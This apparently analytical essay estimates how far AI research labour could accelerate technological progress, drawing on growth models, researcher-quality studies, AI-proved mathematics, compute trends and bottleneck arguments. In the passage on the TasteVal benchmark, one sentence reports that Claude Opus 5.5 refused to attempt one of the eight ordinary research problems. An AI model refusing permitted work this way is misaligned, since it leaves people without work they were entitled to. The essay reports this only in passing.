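The share of American workers who do research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already in research, those who joined later would have lowered the average ability of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) tried to estimate by how much in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They counted scientists and engineers who told a national survey of graduates that they worked in research and development, and used census data to extend the count back to 1960.

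Ekerdt and Wu couldn't observe researchers' ability, so they inferred it from pay. People who switch between research and other graduate jobs are probably the ones for whom the choice was close. Researchers who left for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that someone on the borderline of a research career is less able than the average researcher. From such comparisons, and from the growing spread of researchers' pay, they estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded. The share of graduates who went into research fell, which slightly offset the decline.

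Pay is a debatable measure of a talent for discovery, since employers reward other things too. In a later appendix to the same study, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add two checks that do not rely on pay. On a standard aptitude test, scientists and engineers from a group of young people first surveyed in 1997 scored lower than those from a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores did not show the same drop. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got about 43% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the patent result. Neither of the two explanations would limit AI much, so which one is right hardly matters for the question of what an AI could do.

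Ekerdt and Wu found that correcting for weaker recruits raises the long-run growth rate that semi-endogenous models predict by a factor of 1.85. Steady growth in these models is inversely proportional to β, so the correction amounts to dividing β by 1.85. A β of 3 becomes 1.6, and each doubling of technology then takes three times as much research as the one before, instead of eight times. A cruder allowance for less able graduates, by Bloom and colleagues, removed only a fifth of the decline in research productivity. On either calculation, more than half of the difficulty remains.

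The millionth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, so q stays constant as N rises, and q increases whenever the developer releases a better model.

### A thousand copies of one researcher

However, copies of one AI could share habits as well as ability. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising ideas and 1,000 researchers who each pick one at random. They will try about 632 different ideas, and the other 368 attempts will be repeats. If the researchers are instead copies of an AI that always chooses from the same 50 ideas, they will try at most 50. In the growth equation, this duplication corresponds to a low value of the exponent λ.

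A single coordinator could instead assign each copy a different idea and cover all 1,000. That is much harder to arrange among people, who work for rival firms and often keep their failures secret. So λ could be lower or higher for AI than for people, depending on who runs the copies and how.

So far, the evidence comes mostly from scientists who use AI as a tool. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%. AI probably did not cause the whole difference in output, since productive scientists may have been quicker to take it up. Even allowing for that, the narrowing is small compared with the difference in output. For most of those years, "AI" meant specialised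 tools for analysing data, which attract people to topics with plenty of data.

Better tools can also widen the search. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hill and Stein found that after its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with those already mapped.

Commercial incentives may matter as much as the tools. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps rivals overtake each new product sooner, which reduces the reward for a radical invention. Under some conditions, firms become more adventurous as AI takes over the first research tasks, then more cautious as it takes over the rest. If that happened, research would become more repetitive even though bolder ideas remained to be found.

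### Can numbers replace ability?

Multiplying N by q treats research effort as one quantity, so two researchers of half the ability always equal one of full ability. Most growth models make this assumption. Tadepalli thinks it is implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

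A made-up example shows how badly the assumption can fail. Suppose a proof is a chain of steps, and one mistake ruins it. A strong researcher gets each step right 99% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time. Each works alone, and someone can recognise a correct proof at the end.

| Steps in the proof | Strong researcher's chance | Weak researcher's chance | Weak researchers needed to match one strong one |
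|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | About 14,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | About 10⁻²¹% | About 5 × 10²⁰ |

Hiring more people is a reasonable substitute for hiring better ones on the short proof, but even everyone who has ever lived would be too few for the longest one.

Now suppose a colleague checks every step and sends mistakes back at once. The weak researcher needs about 111 attempts to get through 100 steps and the strong one about 101, so the gap shrinks to 10%. How well more researchers can substitute for better ones therefore depends on the kind of work, and especially on how easily someone can catch errors along the way.

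Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with a range of research tasks, of which an AI can do some share, s, and people must do the rest. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Even with unlimited copies of the AI, total research then cannot exceed a fixed multiple of what the people could do alone:

$$\text{largest multiple} = (1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

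The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, an AI that can do half the tasks increases research at most sixfold, no matter how many copies run. If it can do nine tenths of them, the limit is about 370-fold. Only a more capable AI could exceed these limits. The figures depend heavily on σ, and the model leaves out experiments that need computing power.

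Almost all the historical evidence comes from changes in N, the number of researchers, which grew many times over. Their average ability fell over that time if Ekerdt and Wu are right, and nobody has observed an economy whose researchers became twice as able. The usual estimates of β and λ are therefore a poor guide to the effect of greater ability. They may understate how useful a brilliant AI would be and overstate how useful a vast number of mediocre AIs would be.

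### Problems that people had left open

Mathematics gives the first good look at what happens when AI takes over research from humans. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had only found solutions that were already in the literature. The mistake embarrassed OpenAI, but it also illustrates the burden of knowledge, because people still listed the problems as open after solutions had been published.

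A later OpenAI model did prove a new result on one of Erdős's problems, which had been open for 80 years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented new results on ten problems in fields from geometry to cryptography. Finding them cost about $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's prices, or $200 a problem. People used the model to write up the arguments, and it then translated each one into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of the ten problems was on quantum parallel repetition. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years on that topic as a graduate student and being prouder of the results than of almost anything since.

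On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within a day. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that it was mostly given a single prompt for each problem.

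Some of those problems may have stayed open because few people had tried them, but that cannot be true of VP versus VNP, one of the central questions of theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of more than two billion billion products when written out. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The question was whether the permanent has a comparable shortcut, in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that no such shortcut exists, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. Both proofs come with versions in Lean. They establish a ceiling of the same kind as the minimum number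 of comparisons needed to sort a list.

### Choosing the next experiment

Most research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from programming. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked in the same way and could not use AI to choose experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

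They compared each AI with the best human attempt on each problem. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of them, but excluding it for everyone hardly changes the result.

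The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, measured against the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The final scores matter more for judging whether there is a ceiling, because an AI can reach the experts' level in half the time and then not improve much further. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to allow scores far above the experts', so the slower trend is unlikely to mean that the models had reached the maximum.

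The problems gave quick feedback, their results were easy to verify, and Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen which ones to solve. Deciding what is worth working on may be the harder part of research.

### How scientists rate AI's ideas

AI's proposals for new research look less impressive when scientists judge them. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 AI models the question behind each paper, without the paper's own hypotheses, and asked the models to suggest some. They then wrote to the researchers behind the preprints, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings, scoring the ideas for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and whether they would want to pursue them.

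Models that reason step by step before answering produced a wider range of ideas than models that answer straight away, whose ideas were much alike. This is encouraging, because a thousand copies of a model would add little if they all favoured the same 50 ideas. But all the models proposed null hypotheses, such as that a drug has no effect, even more rarely than people do. If AIs seldom suggest that something doesn't work, dead ends may go unrecorded and other researchers may pursue them.

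Bao and colleagues also analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that report at least one null result had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They attribute the drop to AI, and the timing fits, but other things changed in those years too.

AI did better in earlier surveys. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers who work on language and computing took part in a comparison of AI and expert ideas. The reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher for novelty, by 5.64 to 4.84 out of 10, and saw no significant difference in feasibility. For *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research leaders at Germany's Max Planck institutes rated 4,451 AI-generated project ideas and gave about a quarter of them one of the top two marks.

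These ratings don't measure whether an idea would have worked. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own and care more about whether an idea is likely to be true than whether it is new. These preferences make them poor judges of an AI whose main advantage might be seeing what people miss, though they may be sensible for someone with one laboratory and a three-year grant. The models in the survey were also older than those behind the proofs of late 2026, and 19 of the 26 did not reason before answering. The mathematical results are stronger evidence of what AI can do, because a computer can check a proof regardless of how promising the idea behind it sounded.

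### From proofs to laboratories

Decades of failure by capable people are weak evidence that a field has reached its ceiling. Researchers worked on VP versus VNP for more than 40 years without finding a proof. Their measured productivity on that question would have been zero every year, just as it would have been if no proof existed, but a different researcher eventually found one. At least some of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release followed the same pattern.

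The same may not hold for technology in general. A well-posed mathematical question usually has an answer, even if nobody can find it, but an engineering goal may be physically impossible. A turbine that was 90% efficient at today's temperatures, for example, would exceed Carnot's limit. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and its results are unusually easy to check, so many error-prone attempts can substitute for a few excellent ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

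Even within mathematics, the remaining problems may be harder. The model behind the October release made no reported progress on about 3,600 of the problems it tried. If every problem had had the same one-in-eleven chance, a second attempt by the same model would produce results on about 340 of them. If the first attempt produced results mainly on the easier problems, a second would produce far fewer, and further progress would need a better model or much more computing per problem. The cost of each new result would then rise for AI as it has for people, though from a much lower starting point.

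## Estimating what a much larger research effort would achieve

Suppose AI could do all the thinking that research requires, as well as people do it. The growth equation then gives a rough idea of how far a much larger workforce would get. If research effort jumps to m times today's level and stays there for t years, the solution that earlier added up past research becomes:

$$\frac{A_t}{A_0} = \left(1 + \beta\, g\, m^{\lambda}\, t\right)^{1/\beta}$$

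Here g is the growth rate just before the extra researchers arrive. The formula leaves out laboratories, waiting times, and AI that improves itself.

Suppose β is 3, λ is 1, growth is 1.5% a year and the period is ten years. With a thousand times today's effort, the bracket is 1 + 3 × 0.015 × 1,000 × 10, or 451. Its cube root is 7.67, so technology improves by that factor in ten years. At 1.5% a year, the same improvement would take about 136 years.

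| Research effort, relative to today | Technology after ten years, relative to today | Equivalent years of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 38 |
| 100 | 3.58 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 7.67 | 136 |
| 10,000 | 16.5 | 187 |

The first row comes to less than ten years because growth slows when the workforce stays constant. When β is 3, steady growth of 1.5% needs a workforce that grows by 4.5% a year.

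Research at a thousand times today's effort for a decade amounts to 10,000 years of research at today's level, but it produces only 136 years of progress. Progress at the ordinary rate also requires much more research than today's level would supply. A century of 1.5% annual growth would take about 1,980 years' worth of today's research, because the workforce would have to grow 90-fold along the way. Doing that research in ten years would take 198 times today's effort, so a century of progress in a decade is possible even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

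Each further tenfold increase in research effort only about doubles the technology level again, as much as 51 years of ordinary growth would. Going from 9,000 to 10,000 times today's number of researchers therefore adds far less than going from today's number to 1,000 times as many.

The formula also puts most of the progress at the start. With a thousandfold effort, 85 of the 136 years of progress come in the first year, and growth falls to 3.3% by the tenth. No real economy could change that abruptly, so it is more realistic to assume that the research workforce grows gradually. If effort doubles every year, growth in technology rises towards a steady 23% a year, reaching 16% after five years. Over the decade, this produces about 94 years of progress.

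Crowding lowers these numbers. With λ at 0.75, a thousand times as many researchers speed up research only 178-fold, and the 136 years fall to 98. That figure is slightly too low, because a lower λ also implies a lower β. Lowering β to 2.4 to match gives 116 years. For large workforces, the ratio of λ to β matters most, and it can be estimated from past growth.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the same equation to argue that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That period begins soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, which is when it contributes as much to research as doubling their number would. They think parity is likely within two decades and could come much sooner.

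MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast the supply of AI work is growing. In early 2025 the computing used in the largest training runs was rising about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together, those trends improved training more than tenfold a year. They assume that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls at about the same pace, which is consistent with past prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better test score cost about four cents. The computing available for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year. If models also became ten times cheaper to run, developers could run 25 times as many copies each year.

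The claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort comes from dividing a 2,400% annual rise by a rise of about 4%. Measured in doublings, which are more useful for the growth equation, AI effort grows about 82 times faster.

They regard 25-fold as conservative, because developers could use some of the gains to make AI researchers more able instead of more numerous. Other improvements made after the main training run might add another threefold gain a year. As an example of ability outweighing numbers, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. But one of their footnotes gives a reason for a lower estimate. Research on how best to train language models implies that halving the cost of running a model takes a fourfold improvement in training,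 so a tenfold improvement would cut running costs only about threefold.

Next they ask how much growth would be left after parity. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own development. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing available to run AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year, or a hundred-trillion-fold. (A later passage gives the conservative total as ten-billion-fold, but the listed inputs multiply to ten million.)

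They then account for ideas getting harder to find. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, which implies that technology grows at 1.25% a year when human research effort grows at 4%. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that pace. Because of crowding, an immediate tenfold speed-up needs 21.5 times as many researchers. Keeping up the pace as ideas get harder to find then requires the workforce to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 620 times today's research effort by the end of the decade.

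MacAskill and Moorhouse say that research effort, if it built up smoothly, would need to grow by about 100% a year to produce a century of progress. That is a little low, since solving their equation for a workforce that doubles every year gives 81 years of progress, and a full century takes growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Their estimate for the conservative scenario is a little high. They report a 50-fold improvement in technology, worth more than 300 years of progress, but a direct solution gives about 33-fold, or 280 years. Neither difference changes their conclusion, because fivefold growth is far more than the 2.2-fold required.

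They multiply the required effort by another ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which brings it to about 10,000 times today's. The conservative scenario supplies a thousand times that. The argument therefore has a large margin for error in how fast AI effort grows, and its weak points are elsewhere.

The argument assumes that AI can take over all the thinking in research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent studies by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. If people still have to do part of the research, Tadepalli's limit on what extra copies can add applies, and the argument would not apply until models improve.

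### What the 2026 figures change

AI effort is still growing at roughly the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, though the range is wide.

| Input | Their estimate, early 2025 | Estimates from late 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | Up 4.5-fold a year | Up 5-fold |
| Computing available to run AI | Up 2.5-fold a year | Up 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold |
| Cost of a fixed level of performance | Down 10-fold a year | Down 5-fold to 13-fold |

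The training figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li gives the lower figure of 2.6-fold in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold, faster than raw computing power.

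In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months a newer model could do as well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline of five-fold to ten-fold a year. It also cites work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

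AI gets cheaper partly because chips do, and the growth in computing already includes better chips, so multiplying the 13-fold fall in cost by that growth would count chip improvements twice. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. Dividing that out leaves an efficiency gain of 3.4-fold to 8.7-fold, so the number of AI workers that developers could run grows by about 9-fold to 29-fold a year. The original 25-fold figure is near the top of that range.

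Even this may be too fast for the decade after parity. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year when an AI first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. A forecast that holds AI researchers at human level for ten years and only adds more of them should use the later rate. That reduces workforce growth to about 8-fold a year, which is still above the 5-fold growth in the conservative scenario.

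Spending is a more serious limit. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year and now runs at close to $40 billion a year. Six more years of that growth would bring it to about $160 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces. Epoch AI has also modelled a slowdown in which each tenfold increase in a lab's computing adds a year to the time needed to build more, so a cluster otherwise expected around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

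The conservative scenario requires a thousandfold increase in computing over the decade. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, better chips would supply a 54-fold increase, and annual spending would have to rise about 19-fold to make up the rest. The AI industry already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a 19-fold rise would mean spending many trillions. An economy growing at ten times its normal pace could perhaps afford this, but that assumes the acceleration has already begun. If spending stayed flat, effort would still grow about 3.7-fold a year because of better chips and the scenario's gains in efficiency. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, that is enough for about 210 years of progress in the decade.

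Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. The world has about ten million human researchers. If every agent did research around the clock and matched a human researcher's hourly output, AI would supply 14 to 72 times today's human effort, assuming humans work 40 hours a week. With the first table's settings, ten years of effort at those levels would bring 44 to 78 years of progress. In reality, most agents will do other work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) adds that the same hardware could run billions of cheaper but less capable agents. The table's thousandfold row corresponds to about ten billion human researchers, so reaching it would take several more years of growth in computing or efficiency.

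### Does a ten-millionth researcher still help?

The equation assumes that each doubling of effort speeds up research by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but the conservative scenario applies this rule to a ten-million-fold increase.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. At any moment, there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully divide up the work and combine their results. Better tools and ways of organising research can raise the limit, and in the past they seem to have kept it above the number of researchers. Trammell expects AI to be easier to coordinate than people, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

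MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with an alternative rule in which the pace of research rises with the logarithm of effort. Around today's level of effort, it gives the same answer as a λ of 0.75. Far above it, the two rules separate:

$$\text{speed-up} = m^{0.75} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{speed-up} = 1 + 0.75 \ln m$$

With ten million times today's effort, the first rule gives a speed-up of about 178,000 and the second, logarithmic rule gives a speed-up of 13. If effort stays at that level for ten years and β is 3, the first rule gives 251 years of progress and the second gives 43. The logarithmic rule probably understates the gains, because it leaves no room for better coordination. But the gap between the two results is larger than any plausible error in the estimates of computing and cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear under a logarithmic rule.

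To test what a much larger research effort would achieve, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. According to Trammell, hardly anyone has studied this question.

### How much depends on β

The forecast depends heavily on the difficulty exponent. The next table again uses a thousandfold research effort for ten years, with λ at 1, and also shows how much effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade.

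| β | Technology after ten years, relative to today | Equivalent years of ordinary growth | Effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 334 | 23 times today's |
| 2 | 17.3 | 190 | 64 times |
| 3 | 7.67 | 136 | 198 times |
| 5 | 3.76 | 88 | 2,400 times |
| 10 | 2.08 | 49 | 2.2 million times |

Some economists put β close to zero. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) describes a study by Klüppel and Knott, who estimated that β was slightly below zero, meaning that existing knowledge made new ideas slightly easier to find. They blamed the fall in research productivity on worse management of research. If β were zero, ten years of a thousandfold effort would produce 10,000 years of progress. A result that extreme is a good reason not to apply any single estimate to a workforce so far outside past experience.

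Almeida and colleagues themselves doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, which they define as 30% or more a year. In their simulations, it happened only under narrow and perhaps unlikely conditions. This conflicts with the century-in-a-decade forecast less than it seems, because they mostly model AI as a tool that helps human researchers and dismiss as science fiction AI that could replace them. They also ask whether growth could keep accelerating indefinitely, while a century in a decade needs only ten years of growth at about 12.5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say the paper contains a calculation error.

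If β stays constant, the forecast holds even if β is fairly high. In the conservative scenario, with λ at 0.75, the decade would bring less than a century of progress only if β were above 7.5, which is more than three times the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

The greater risk is that β will change. Bloom and colleagues estimated it from a period in which American technology improved roughly threefold. The thousandfold workforce would raise technology to nearly eight times today's level, and the conservative scenario would raise it to 33 times. Nobody has measured how hard ideas are to find at those levels.

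Suppose β stays at 3 until technology reaches three times today's level, which would take a thousandfold workforce about seven months. If β remained at 3 after that, the decade would bring the 136 years of progress already calculated. If new methods made ideas easier to find and β fell to 1, it would bring 195 years. If β rose to 10, it would bring 100 years, and each further tenfold increase in effort would add about 15 years instead of 51. If three times today's level were a ceiling, the decade would bring 73 years of progress, all in the first seven months, and no increase in the workforce could add more.

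## Allowing for experiments, equipment and waiting time

A thousandfold increase in AI researchers would not bring a matching increase in laboratories, telescopes or patients. The growth equation doesn't capture this limit because it combines everything research needs into a single quantity of effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments by requiring ten times as much effort, which assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. If it can't, research could slow to the rate at which laboratories can run experiments, even with plenty of good ideas left to test.

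### When tasks need each other

Suppose 100 people spend half their time designing experiments and half running them, and AI takes over all the design work. They can now spend all their time running experiments, so they run twice as many. If each experiment teaches them as much as before, research output doubles, and a faster AI would add nothing. Better designs might teach them more per experiment and raise output further, but there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed number of experiments.

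Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build this into the growth equation. As in Tadepalli's later model, research consists of complementary tasks, some done by machines and some by people, so growth ends up depending on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They compare this to the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, in which the parts of an economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of its spending. They point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up.

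They treat this problem separately from the difficulty of finding ideas. They say AI may be a better fisherman but can't change what is in the pond. When research tasks are complementary, a shortage of equipment, experiments or time could slow progress even if many ideas remain to be found.

### How much AI can add when people do the rest

Number the tasks continuously from 0 to 1, and let r(i) be the effort that goes into task i. Total research effort S, the quantity in the growth equation, is then:

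$$S = \left(\int_0^1 r(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative. A task that gets little effort then adds a large term to the integral, which lowers S, while a task that gets unlimited effort adds nothing to it.

Without AI, N people who spread themselves evenly put N into every task, and S equals N. Now let AI do a share s of the tasks without limit. Those tasks drop out of the integral, and the people can all move to the remaining ones, where each task gets N/(1 − s):

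$$S_{\max} = \left((1-s)\left(\frac{N}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = N\,(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

This is the same cap that limited the value of extra AI copies earlier, and Tadepalli proves that no other way of dividing the work could exceed it.

Part of the gain comes from moving people to the tasks AI hasn't taken over, which multiplies the effort on each of those tasks by 1/(1 − s). But if those tasks are experiments, the extra people need equipment. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks and everyone displaced moves to experiments, the laboratories need ten times as much equipment. If nobody builds it, the factor of 1/(1 − s) disappears and the cap falls to N(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). The table gives the cap with and without the extra equipment, as a multiple of what people could do alone.

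| Share of tasks AI does | Cap, σ = 0.61 | Cap, σ = 0.2 | No new equipment, σ = 0.61 | No new equipment, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 370 | 18 | 37 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 134,000 | 316 | 1,340 | 3.2 |

Research effort gets close to the cap even with a finite AI workforce. With half the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, an AI workforce ten times the size of the human one would raise research effort 4.3-fold, and one a hundred times the size would raise it 5.5-fold.

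In the earlier estimate, making a century of progress in a decade required 198 times today's research effort. Even with unlimited equipment, effort cannot rise that much until AI can do 87% of research tasks if σ is 0.61, or 98.5% if σ is 0.2. A forecast of very fast progress therefore depends heavily on how well AI can do the last few per cent of research tasks.

The cap applies only at a given degree of automation, and it limits the rate of research without putting a ceiling on technology. In the growth equation, research effort held at six times today's level would still eventually pass any level of technology. Without crowding, it would do so in a sixth of the time today's effort would take.

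The cap doubles if the number of people and the amount of equipment both double, and it rises whenever AI becomes able to do another task. Aghion and colleagues examine what happens if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If that fraction is a tenth, the cap rises by 31% a year when σ is 0.61 and by 14% when σ is 0.2. If β is 3 and there is enough AI and equipment to keep up with the cap, technology would eventually grow by about 9% a year in the first case and 4.5% in the second, even if the number of people didn't grow. A single jump in automation raises the level of technology but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

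### How weak are the weak links?

Nobody has measured σ for research as a whole. Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 comes from GATE, an Epoch AI model of automation. Models of this kind rely on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the economy. Tadepalli allows for anything from 0 to 0.83, which puts the cap between 2 and 59 when AI does half the tasks.

There are good reasons to think σ is below 1, at least for the economy. Aghion and colleagues argue that if σ were above 1, machines could make up for any shortage of researchers, and investment in ordinary machines would have produced explosive growth long before AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds evidence from computers. Computing has become much cheaper and more plentiful, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers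 could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and call the tasks "weak links", because the scarcest ones limit what an economy can produce. They calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at thinking work that now accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. That figure is low partly because they hold everything else fixed, as in the table's columns without new equipment.

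They also simulate an economy that uses complementary tasks to produce both goods and ideas. If automation continues much as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, in which case it eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. These results are preliminary, but the gap between them shows that the forecast depends as much on how fast AI removes weak links as on the weak links themselves.

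In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. An optimist can accept the model and still expect fast growth if they think AI will soon be able to do nearly everything.

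### Researchers and computing power at AI companies

Many AI research experiments are training runs, so the equipment they need is computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of computing power for experiments as a separate bottleneck from a shortage of people or of computing power to run AI researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can make up for missing computing power. They collected estimates of staff numbers, pay, computing use and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay in that period. If companies respond by buying far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price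 of computing was associated with about 2.6% more research computing per employee, which puts σ at 2.58. On that estimate, better thinking could largely replace experiments.

But a company that has ten times as much computing power and trains models ten times as large can't test any more ideas at full size. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

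So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. There are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. How far thinking can replace computing in AI research is still an open question.

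### What scientists report

The best evidence for science in general is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and examined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that leaves time for about 21% more of their other work.

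Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026) adds in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and about a third did in the physical sciences and engineering.

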